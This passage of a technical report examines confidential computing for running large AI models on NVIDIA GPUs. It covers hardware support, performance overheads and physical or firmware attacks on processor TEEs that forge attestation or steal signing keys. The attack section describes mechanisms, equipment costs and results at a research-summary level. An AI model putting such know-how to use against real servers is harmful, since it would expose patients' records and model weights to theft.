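It also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. The 96-bit counter used to encrypt each PCIe message can't repeat a value under the same key, so when its values run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with high-level access could collect a large amount of ciphertext under one key and try to break that key. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the virtual machine and start another.

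Protected PCIe therefore supports a narrower version of the argument. An update could extend the trust boundary to more chips if they already had their own roots of trust, but it could not give Hopper fast encryption between GPUs.

### Eight Blackwell GPUs

According to NVIDIA, Blackwell added NVLink encryption, and HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs connected this way. Someone who tapped a link between GPUs would see ciphertext, which removes the main weakness of Protected PCIe.

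Customers had to wait for software before they could use several B200s together in confidential mode. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported only one B200 in each confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. By June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* had reported running models on eight B200s in confidential mode, with encrypted NVLink and Intel processors that support TDX. The chip had not changed. Customers cannot use a chip's features until the driver, firmware and host software support them, and this delay is relevant to the newer racks too.

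Confidential mode still blocks multicast through the NVSwitches, in which a GPU sends the same data to several others at once, so programs have to use another method. NVIDIA's Confidential Containers, a system for running Kubernetes applications in confidential virtual machines, also restricts how customers configure a server's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 require the customer to put every GPU on the server in confidential mode and, when using several, to assign them all to one virtual machine. A hospital can't share an eight-GPU server with another customer under these rules.

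Different kinds of virtual machine don't always support the same hardware. NVIDIA tested its confidential mode on an HGX B300 in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. A draft of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for Confidential Containers also included the B300, but the list in the 1.0.0 release notes omits it. A customer has to check the exact combination of GPU, processor and software, not just the GPU generation.

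### Connecting several servers

Ten trillion weights do not fit in the memory of one server with eight B200s. They would fit on four such servers, which have 5,856 GB of memory in total, but the servers would have to communicate over a network.

On an ordinary server, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly. GPU confidential mode blocks it, because the network card is outside the protected boundary. Data between two GPUs on different servers has to take a longer route:

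1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and passes it through the bounce buffer to its confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the network, and leaves the ciphertext where the network card can read it.
3. The network card sends the ciphertext to the second server.
4. The second virtual machine decrypts it, encrypts it under its own GPU's key, and passes it through another bounce buffer.

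*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that encrypted PCIe traffic on one machine reached only about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The current software encrypts a GPU's traffic on one processor core at a time, and adding threads did not help. The paper did not measure transfers between servers.

For a rough calculation, suppose each exchange in the split 60-layer model carries 8,192 two-byte numbers per text token. For the 100,000-token patient records, one exchange carries about 1.6 GB. Tensor parallelism with two exchanges per layer would move at least 197 GB, which takes about 20 seconds at 10 GB per second, compared with about 0.2 seconds over a Blackwell GPU's NVLink. Dividing the traffic among eight GPUs would help, but the servers would still spend much of their time waiting.

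Pipeline parallelism suits this slow path better. If each server holds a block of consecutive layers, the records cross between two neighbouring servers only once, which takes about 0.16 seconds. The developer could use tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them. Large confidential models can therefore run on several servers, but the developer has fewer ways to arrange them.

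The restriction also affects services that read prompts on one server and write answers on another. This can use GPUs more efficiently, but the first server has to send the whole key-value cache to the second. At 10 GB per second, the 25 GB cache for the patient records would take 2.5 seconds to arrive.

#### How TDISP would remove the detour

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for admitting a PCIe device directly into a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and measurements, and the device locks its configuration so that the host can't change it undetected. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory over an encrypted PCIe connection, without a bounce buffer. If someone changes the locked configuration, the device stops operating in this mode until the virtual machine has checked it again.

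With TDISP, a virtual machine could admit both its GPU and its network card into its trust boundary. The two devices could then exchange data directly. Data sent between servers would still need encryption.

TDISP needs support in the processor, the GPU and the network card. The processor has to let approved devices reach private memory while blocking all others. The GPU and the network card must each be able to attest themselves, and each needs circuits that can encrypt PCIe traffic at full speed. If any of the three lacks this support, the data has to take the longer route. A cloud company therefore can't add TDISP to an old server just by installing a new GPU.

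Supermicro advertises Blackwell GPUs as the first with TEE-I/O, the industry's name for this kind of direct access. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested a B200 system in 2026 that still used bounce buffers. According to the paper, the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for it. The GPU may have supported TEE-I/O before the rest of the system did, as with encrypted NVLink.

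### Racks and the Grace processor

Connecting many more GPUs with NVLink inside one rack can avoid the network. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks each contain 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Supermicro describes the GB300 version as a single massive GPU for models with over one trillion weights. A model with ten trillion weights would fit easily in one of these racks.

The obstacle to protecting this rack is its processors. It uses 36 of NVIDIA's own Grace processors instead of AMD or Intel chips. GPU confidential mode normally needs a confidential virtual machine alongside it, and Grace has no TEE to provide one. NVIDIA's table comparing Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera.

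NVIDIA's Grace CPU does not support Arm CCA, although its cores are based on Armv9, the version of Arm's architecture that introduced CCA. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA fixed the design of Grace before Arm fully ratified CCA, and had decided that getting the processor to market quickly mattered more than waiting. NVIDIA made this decision before most customers had a Grace processor, and an update could not reverse it.

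Google seems to have run into a similar problem with its own AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google paired the first confidential version of these chips with AMD processors, probably because its audited confidential-computing software runs only on AMD and Intel's architecture.

#### Conflicting claims about Grace

Other pages give the impression that Grace racks have always supported confidential computing. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, also on NVIDIA's forum, a customer learned that a small computer with an Arm processor and a Blackwell GPU lacked the feature. The customer asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips, including the GB200, lacked it, and was told that only the small model did. Supermicro advertises confidential computing for the GB300 NVL72 and says that Intel TDX or AMD SEV provides the protection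 on the processor side.

Supermicro's explanation can't be right for that rack, because the same page lists Grace processors in it, and Grace has neither TDX nor SEV. The explanation does fit the HGX B300 server that the page also advertises. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for Confidential Containers includes only AMD and Intel processors, which is consistent with the forum's explanation of Grace. The Blackwell GPUs in the rack have the hardware for confidential mode, but Grace can't provide the confidential virtual machine that should go with them.

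#### Renting the whole machine

In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, another way to use these racks. A bare-metal customer gets the whole physical machine and installs the host software, so it runs without the cloud company's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks at the same time. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Google would be among the first cloud companies to offer this on GB300 racks.

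This looks like a way around the limits of Grace, although NVIDIA does not present it as one. A customer who controls the host software has less need for a TEE to protect a virtual machine from it. The customer still needs evidence that the operator hasn't altered the software before or during start-up. Without a TEE on the processor, that evidence would presumably come from measured boot with a chip such as a TPM. With a TPM, the customer still has to trust the host, which is acceptable here because the host software is the customer's own.

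The change helps the developer more than the hospital. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement for AI labs and model providers with dedicated hosts. It puts the owner of the infrastructure outside the trust boundary but keeps the tenant's host software and administrators inside it. If the developer rents the rack, it can protect its weights from the cloud company, but the hospital has to trust the developer's administrators with patient records that a confidential virtual machine could have kept from them. If the hospital rents the rack, the developer has to trust the hospital's staff, who would control the machine that decrypts the weights.

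Data in the Grace processor's memory also has weaker protection than it would in a confidential virtual machine. Running on bare metal removes the operator's software from the machine but does not by itself encrypt the memory.

### What changes with Vera Rubin

NVIDIA announced rack-scale confidential computing for the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat described the NVL72 as the first rack to protect CPUs, GPUs and NVLink together, with encryption on every connection between them. The rack's 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs form what NVIDIA calls a unified security domain.

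The main difference from the Grace racks is Vera, which has the TEE that Grace lacked. NVIDIA also doubled the NVLink bandwidth to 3,600 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The encryption circuits must therefore handle data twice as fast as Blackwell's to avoid slowing the link, which is another reason this protection has to be built into the chip.

Vera's own memory could also become useful for confidential models. Each processor can have up to 1.5 terabytes, or 54 terabytes across the rack, and NVIDIA suggests moving part of the key-value cache there when GPU memory is full. On the B200 system, the cache would have to travel over the slow encrypted PCIe path, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* advises customers to keep it on the GPU. Vera connects to its GPUs at 1,800 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. If confidential mode preserves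 that speed, moving the 25 GB cache would take about 0.03 seconds, compared with two and a half seconds on the B200 system.

#### Attesting a rack as one system

The hospital now needs evidence about at least 108 chips, plus the switches. If each Rubin GPU's report can contain up to 64 measurements, like the H100's, the 72 GPUs alone could produce 4,608 measurements to check against reference values. Software can do this quickly, but one wrong reference value could stop the whole rack from receiving its keys.

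The verifier also has to check that the chips are connected to each other. Even with a single GPU, the operator could try to pass off a report from a GPU in another server, and in a rack it could try this with any of the 72 GPUs. The verifier could rule this out if each chip signed the identities of the chips it is linked to, and if the links were encrypted with keys that only those chips had.

In the summary of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both engineers at NVIDIA, said they would present the company's approach to attesting the GPUs, processors and switches of a Vera Rubin rack as one trusted system. They listed binding separate parts together, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, among the challenges the industry still had to solve. Different suppliers implement the standards inconsistently, and the standards for attestation policies have gaps.

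Maintenance makes attestation harder. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also announced "zero downtime" maintenance for the rack. If technicians can replace a part while the hospital's model is running, the original attestation no longer covers the whole machine, so the rack has to attest the new part before any other chip sends it data.

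#### What customers can switch on

Customers could rent Vera Rubin racks by the autumn of 2026. On October 1, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave had made them available. Later that month, ServerNews reported that Google planned to offer them in Europe in November.

The evidence for confidential mode on those racks is much weaker. According to Sina, NVIDIA's October announcement extended support to Grace Blackwell racks and to two smaller Rubin systems, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8, which each have eight Rubin GPUs and use x86 processors. Sina's report does not list the Vera Rubin NVL72. ServerNews also used a GB300 rack as its example in describing Google's plans for rack-scale confidential computing.

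NVIDIA may already have counted the Vera Rubin NVL72 as supported in October. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the rack's protection in the present tense and says the Rubin platform supports confidential computing. But it refers customers elsewhere for the supported combinations of GPU and processor, and its list for Confidential Containers has no entry for Vera or Rubin. None of these sources gives a date or a tested configuration for confidential mode across the full rack. As of December 2026, customers should treat full-rack confidential mode as an announced feature until NVIDIA or a cloud company confirms that they can switch it on and attest it.

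A hospital that wants to keep its records from both the cloud company and the developer's administrators therefore has to plan on using at most eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. With 288 GB each, eight GPUs can hold about 4.6 trillion 4-bit weights, with no memory left for conversations. A ten-trillion-weight model would need at least three such servers, connected by the slower path through their processors.

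## What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode reduces a server's output, so a hospital that runs its model this way may need to rent extra GPUs. Published tests report losses ranging from less than 1% to about half. Much of the difference depends on how often the software sends data across a protected boundary, because the protection slows communication far more than calculation.

### Calculation and communication

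A GPU in confidential mode calculates at almost full speed because the data in its protected memory is unencrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, had an NVIDIA B300 multiply matrices 96,000 times in a row without communicating with the CPU. The run took 7.03 seconds with confidential mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on. In a separate test, confidential mode reduced GPU memory speed by about 9%.

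The delays come from sending commands to the GPU, copying data between the processor and the GPU, and exchanging data between GPUs.

The processor directs the GPU with short commands, most of which tell it to run one small program. A language model can need hundreds of commands for each piece of text it produces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the most detailed of the tests, found that one command took 3.45 microseconds on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. Confidential mode therefore adds at least about 12 microseconds to each command, regardless of how much work the command starts. The delay was longer when all eight GPUs in the server were in confidential mode together, with a command taking about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*,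 saw a similar jump between one B300 and several, but not on the older H200. They could not explain the jump, but observed that most of the delay came from preparation before the encryption.

Copies between the processor and the GPU pass through the bounce buffer, and software on the processor has to encrypt them. On Yin and Wang's B300, this cut the speed of large copies from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The fixed time needed to set up each transfer affects small copies more. A program normally starts a copy and continues with other work, but in confidential mode it has to wait until the copy finishes.

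NVIDIA's software can automatically move pages of memory between the processor and the GPU when either needs them. Programs that use this feature can run much more slowly in confidential mode. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports a GPU program that took about 164,000 times as long.

In the B200 study, NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth between GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. A very small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The exchange in which all GPUs add up their partial results slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The study lists this as a 10% loss, but its figures give 16%.

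### The B200 experiment

Confidential.ai, a company that builds confidential computing systems, ran the B200 study on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. Each comparison used the same GPUs, disks and model files. In the protected run, the GPUs were in confidential mode and TDX protected the virtual machine. In the other run, both protections were off.

The researchers restarted the system before every run because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next test. Before they did this, they measured a 16% performance loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%.

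#### A worked example

A serving program runs a model for many users at once. In each step, it produces one text token for every conversation in the current batch. The study proposes a simple rule for the time that confidential mode adds:

extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

Its example is a nine-billion-weight model running on one B200 under vLLM, a widely used serving program, with a batch of eight conversations. vLLM can record a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command. But vLLM breaks the recording at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), so each step still needs about 185 commands.

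- Unprotected step: 8 tokens ÷ 1,772 tokens per second = 4.51 ms
- Predicted extra time: 185 × 12 microseconds = 2.22 ms
- Predicted protected step: 4.51 + 2.22 = 6.73 ms
- Measured protected step: 8 tokens ÷ 1,179 tokens per second = 6.79 ms

Confidential mode makes the step about 50% longer, which reduces throughput by a third. A larger batch would spread the same 2.22 ms delay over more work. If the unprotected step took 15 ms, the delay would lengthen it by only 15%.

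The rule is less exact than the close match suggests. In a synthetic test from the same study, 181 separate commands added 3.7 ms to a step, or about 20 microseconds each. The study's second explanation for the vLLM result is that copies hold up the program. Yin and Wang reached a similar conclusion when they profiled vLLM on a B300. In their test, 1,138 small copies each took about 1.36 ms longer in confidential mode, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Sending commands one by one slowed their protected and unprotected runs equally.

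Changing how the program sends commands gives better evidence that they matter. In the synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the program sent its commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them all in one CUDA graph. The rule is therefore useful for deciding what to fix, but it can't reliably predict the slowdown on another server.

#### A GPU that waits for its own results

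The B200 study also found large losses with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. After every step, SGLang copies the new tokens from the GPU to the processor to send them to users and check which answers are complete. On an unprotected machine, SGLang prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, it can't prepare the next step until the copy finishes, and the GPU is idle until that step is ready.

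The protection reduced the throughput of an eight-billion-parameter model on one B200 by 34% with 16 conversations and by 39% with 64. With 64, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, so it drew 543 watts instead of 687.

The main remedy is to give the copy to a separate thread, a part of the program that can wait while the rest continues. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 lost less than 1% of its speed at every load from one to 32 conversations. In tests with varied prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

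The two sets of results come from different models, so the patches do not account for all of the improvement. A model with 72 billion weights takes longer on each step, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time. But the study also reports that the patches reduced the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching the unprotected speed.

#### Four and eight GPUs

For larger models, the study used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on patched SGLang. With 32 conversations, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens, the model lost 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs. In two sessions on eight GPUs, the losses were 2.8% and 3.6%. These are the study's most dependable figures because they come from medians of five runs per configuration. Most of its other results come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points.

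The protection reduces speed more when answers are shorter. At the same prompt length on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The model processes the whole prompt at once, so the GPUs exchange results for all its tokens over the encrypted links. While writing the answer, they exchange results for only one new token per conversation at a time. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from reading the prompt over more output.

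A hospital that wants short summaries of long patient records would have the kind of workload that the protection slows more. In tests with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its speed when pairs of GPUs shared the work of each attention layer. A different model, with 397 billion weights, lost 1.9% when each GPU handled attention for its own conversations. The hospital could reduce its loss considerably with the second arrangement, if its model fits.

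#### Training

Training requires frequent exchanges between GPUs, and the study attributes the entire slowdown it measured to them. For a 41-billion-weight model in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. The study summarises the bf16 slowdown as 10% to 13%, but the 41-billion-weight model took 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Faster arithmetic shortens the calculations but not the encrypted exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of each step.

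Verma and Drean measured larger slowdowns in training on eight B300s. Throughput fell by 21% when they trained all of a 70-billion-weight model, and by 30% when they trained only a small set of added weights. The second method needs less calculation but much of the same coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the training time.

### Why other tests give different figures

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-weight model on a B300 server, with between four and 256 conversations. The protection reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 results reach that level, and the average is about 96%. NVIDIA ran the test without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A customer who normally uses that option might see a larger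 loss.

Yin and Wang, who published their work through Phala, found speed losses of 13% to 27% on a single B300. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, measured losses of 30% to 48% for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on eight B300s.

| Test | GPUs | Serving program | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 study, 8-billion-weight model | One B200 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
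| B200 study, 72-billion-weight model | One B200 | Patched SGLang | Under 1% at most settings |
| B200 study, 229-billion-weight model | Four or eight B200s | Patched SGLang | 1.5–3.6% with long answers |
| NVIDIA, 397-billion-weight model | B300 server | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang, models of 26 to 35 billion weights | One B300 | Standard vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean, Kimi K2.6 | Eight B300s | Standard vLLM | 30–48% |

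Software seems to explain most of the difference in the table. All the results below 10% come from patched SGLang, while those above it come from standard programs. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern across their Blackwell tests. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% with a serving program that NVIDIA had adapted, and by about 30% with standard vLLM under heavy load.

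The slowdown also depends on the workload. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived at a fixed, low rate, because the server had spare time to absorb the delays. With Kimi K2.6, Verma and Drean found the greatest loss with a single user and the smallest with 32 users and long prompts. Speculative decoding, in which the program guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, raised the slowdown on one Blackwell GPU from roughly a quarter to as much as 70%. The technique normally saves time, but it adds trips between the processor and the GPU.

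Faster hardware can increase the relative loss, because it shortens the calculations but not the fixed delays. Yin and Wang report that a workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though the two tests had to use different versions of vLLM. The B300 remained faster despite the larger loss.

All of these figures come from companies that sell or build confidential computing systems and have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, or that their own software can reduce it. Yin and Wang's B300 results are mostly from single runs, because they had the machine for a limited time. Still, the companies agree that standard software loses much more speed than adapted software, and a customer could repeat the tests using their published settings.

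### Processors and the H100

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested models running entirely on Intel processors, as well as on an H100. Intel supplied hardware for the work. On a single processor, SGX slowed Llama 2 models by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%, compared with running directly on the machine. A virtual machine without TDX slowed the models by 2% to 5%, so only part of the TDX slowdown comes from TDX itself.

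Processors encrypt their main memory, so even calculation slows down when it has to fetch a lot of data. Under TDX, the loss rose to between 12% and 24% when the work ran across two processors, because the link between them encrypts its traffic and TDX ignored instructions to keep data close to the processor using it. With SGX, the overhead on two processors reached 230%.

For a small model with few users, a processor can still be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, for a model with seven billion weights, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage disappeared when the batch reached 128 conversations. A hospital department with a small model might therefore not need a GPU, but a model with a trillion weights would be far too slow on processors.

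On the H100, the same model lost between 4% and 8% of its speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on Google's cloud. They divided the difference by the protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as is usual, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. They did not look for the causes, and their models and pattern of requests differed from those of Chrapek and colleagues.

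Wang and colleagues also found that the larger model reached its limit sooner in confidential mode. It stopped improving at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected server kept improving up to about 40. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity to start, then testing with real traffic. That seems sensible for the hospital, since a test with only a few users would not reveal the lower limit.

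### What software can recover

Software can remove most of the speed loss on a single GPU by sending fewer commands and not waiting for copies. SGLang's patches do both. They also change the clock used by a tool that SGLang relies on to time several versions of each GPU program and pick the fastest. Confidential mode disables some precise GPU timers because an attacker could use them to learn about the data, and without working timers the tool could pick a slow version.

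vLLM users can recover part of the loss with a single setting that makes the program finish each copy before it prepares the next step. In Yin and Wang's test, this raised the protected speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on the unprotected machine. They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. Their summary says that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap, but their measurements show that it reached 92% of the unprotected speed, which closes only about half of the gap.

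These remedies weaken the promise that existing programs can run in confidential mode without changes. The programs do run, but a customer who uses them as they are may need half as many GPUs again. (A 34% loss leaves 66% of the output, and 1 ÷ 0.66 is about 1.5.)

#### What remains on a given chip

Confidential mode encrypts traffic on Blackwell's NVLink and blocks multicast. Software cannot change either restriction, so it can only reduce the data that the GPUs exchange. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as much text on four GPUs as on eight, so using all eight added encrypted traffic for little gain.

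Encryption may not be the main reason that exchanges between GPUs are slower. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They suspect NVIDIA's closed firmware. On Blackwell, a 60-layer model with two exchanges per layer would lose 1.2 to 1.8 ms per step. But the B200 study measured no loss on eight GPUs with one to eight conversations, when a fixed delay should be most visible. That study used SGLang's own method of exchanging data, so the delay probably depends on the communication software as well as the chip.

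#### What TDISP should change

According to the *AMD SEV-SNP* primer, admitting a device directly into the confidential virtual machine with TDISP removes the copying through bounce buffers and the software encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, expect this approach to be faster for the same reason. It should help most with large copies, such as moving a key-value cache to the processor's memory and back. In Yin and Wang's test, confidential mode increased the wait for an answer from 405 to 935 ms when the server had to restore a saved cache.

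TDISP's effect on commands is harder to predict, because it might not shorten the preparation that Verma and Drean observed before encryption. It also does not affect encryption on NVLink. Neither the B200 study nor *The Serialized Bridge* measured TDISP, and *CVM-Store* (2026) reported in October that TDISP was not yet widely available commercially.

#### Start-up and attestation

The B200 study did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or to complete attestation. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. That is true of the exchange that releases the key to the weights, but a service that attests every new connection repeats some of the work for each user.

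Start-up time matters most to a service that adds machines when it is busy, and loading the weights can take much of that time. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and sending the weights through them in parallel.

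## Physical attacks, stolen attestation keys and trust in the manufacturer

Every check by the hospital and the developer relies on the assumption that only a genuine chip can sign its attestation reports, and that it signs only true ones. Since 2024, researchers have broken this assumption on server processors from AMD and Intel. Most of their attacks need access to the machine's memory modules, and the equipment costs about $10 to $1,000.

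### Why a stolen key is worse than a stolen record

An attacker who reads the memory of one confidential virtual machine gets the patient records in it, but one who steals the machine's signing key can forge attestation reports on an ordinary computer. The attacker signs a report that contains the approved measurements, the key broker's latest challenge and a hash of the attacker's own public key. The developer's verifier accepts the report, so the broker sends the key to the weights in a form that the attacker can read. The same forgery works against every data owner whose verifier accepts that chip, until someone discovers the theft and revokes the signing key.

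A forger can put anything in the report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote that received "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, despite its nonsensical measurements. That level covers only the hardware and firmware, so a careful data owner would have checked the measurements separately and rejected them, but the forger could just as easily have copied the approved ones.

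Attestation keys had leaked before. *SGAxe* describes how researchers used an earlier attack on SGX to retrieve an attestation key and pass off fake enclaves as genuine. The recent attacks instead exploit how server processors encrypt main memory.

### What server chips gave up for more memory

Early SGX protected a small area of memory very thoroughly. In simplified form, it encrypted each block of data like this:

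ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The counter changed on every write, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. The processor also checked the counter when it read the block back, so it could detect if someone had restored an old copy. But the processor had to store and protect all the counters, which took extra memory and extra reads.

Server processors leave the counter out:

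ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel made this change to raise SGX's protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

Without the counter, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes each patient's test result to the same address, someone watching the memory sees the same ciphertext for every positive result and a different one for every negative result. They can then work out all the results from knowing one patient's. The processor also can't detect that someone has put back an old block, because the old ciphertext is still valid.

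On earlier AMD chips, the hypervisor could watch ciphertext patterns in memory without special equipment. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights from such patterns. AMD's Zen 5 server chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a device attached to the memory.

### Four attacks on memory

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already leaked data from two SGX applications by watching the connection between the processor and its memory (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, 2019). The newer attacks are far cheaper. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching this connection at around $170,000, which made the threat seem remote.

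| Attack | Systems affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP, with a minor leak on Intel | Usually brief access to a memory module | About $10 | False attestation and replay of encrypted memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | A device on the motherboard | About $50 | Ability to read and change SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
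| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A device on the motherboard | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A device on the motherboard and control of the host's operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

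BadRAM exploits a small chip on each memory module that stores the module's size. A false size can make the processor use two addresses for one physical location, which is called aliasing. SEV-SNP's table records an owner for each address, so an attacker can use one address to change data that the table protects under the other. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the researchers could falsify remote attestation on AMD's processors, but on Intel's they could see only patterns of writes to memory. AMD's genuine key signed the false report, so they didn't need to steal it.

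AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases at start-up. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity and warns that an attacker with full control of the host's software may not need physical access if the server has a non-compliant memory module.

Battering RAM gets past that start-up check with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device behaves normally during the check and starts redirecting addresses afterward, when someone flips a switch. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, concluded that the software fixes for BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

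WireTap's interposer only observes and relies on the repeated ciphertexts. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it yielded an attestation key within 45 minutes. The machine had "fully trusted status" at the time, according to The Hacker News.

 

The researchers used the stolen key to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain service, and received the secret seed that its machines share.

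TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory and to TDX. Intel's signing software reads values from memory in a pattern that depends on a secret number, so the researchers could recover a key by recognising repeated ciphertexts during a single signature. They obtained the PCK, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, and could then create attestation keys of their own. Reported attack times range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

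In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report taking signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. Unmitigated Risk makes a broader claim, that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from AMD's chips too. The narrower result is still serious for the hospital, because an attacker who can take the private key behind its TLS connection in the same way has what the relay attack on attested TLS requires.

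### The effect on GPU attestation

Measured software on the main processor ties a GPU's report to the hospital's virtual machine, but someone with an Intel attestation key can falsely report that this software is running. Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX quote and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

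Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chip makers. For NVIDIA, this is true only of the combined system, because the researchers did not take a key from a GPU or read its protected memory. The distinction would not help the hospital, whose records would go to the attacker's computer instead of the genuine GPU.

### A root secret stolen with software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted an even more valuable secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack needs no physical access, but the attacker must control the host and be able to replace its stored firmware, which an operator can do through a server's management interface.

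They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's secret fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and used this to recover the seed from which the chip derives every VCEK. Anyone with that seed can calculate the keys for every firmware version and sign a report claiming that the chip runs any of those versions.

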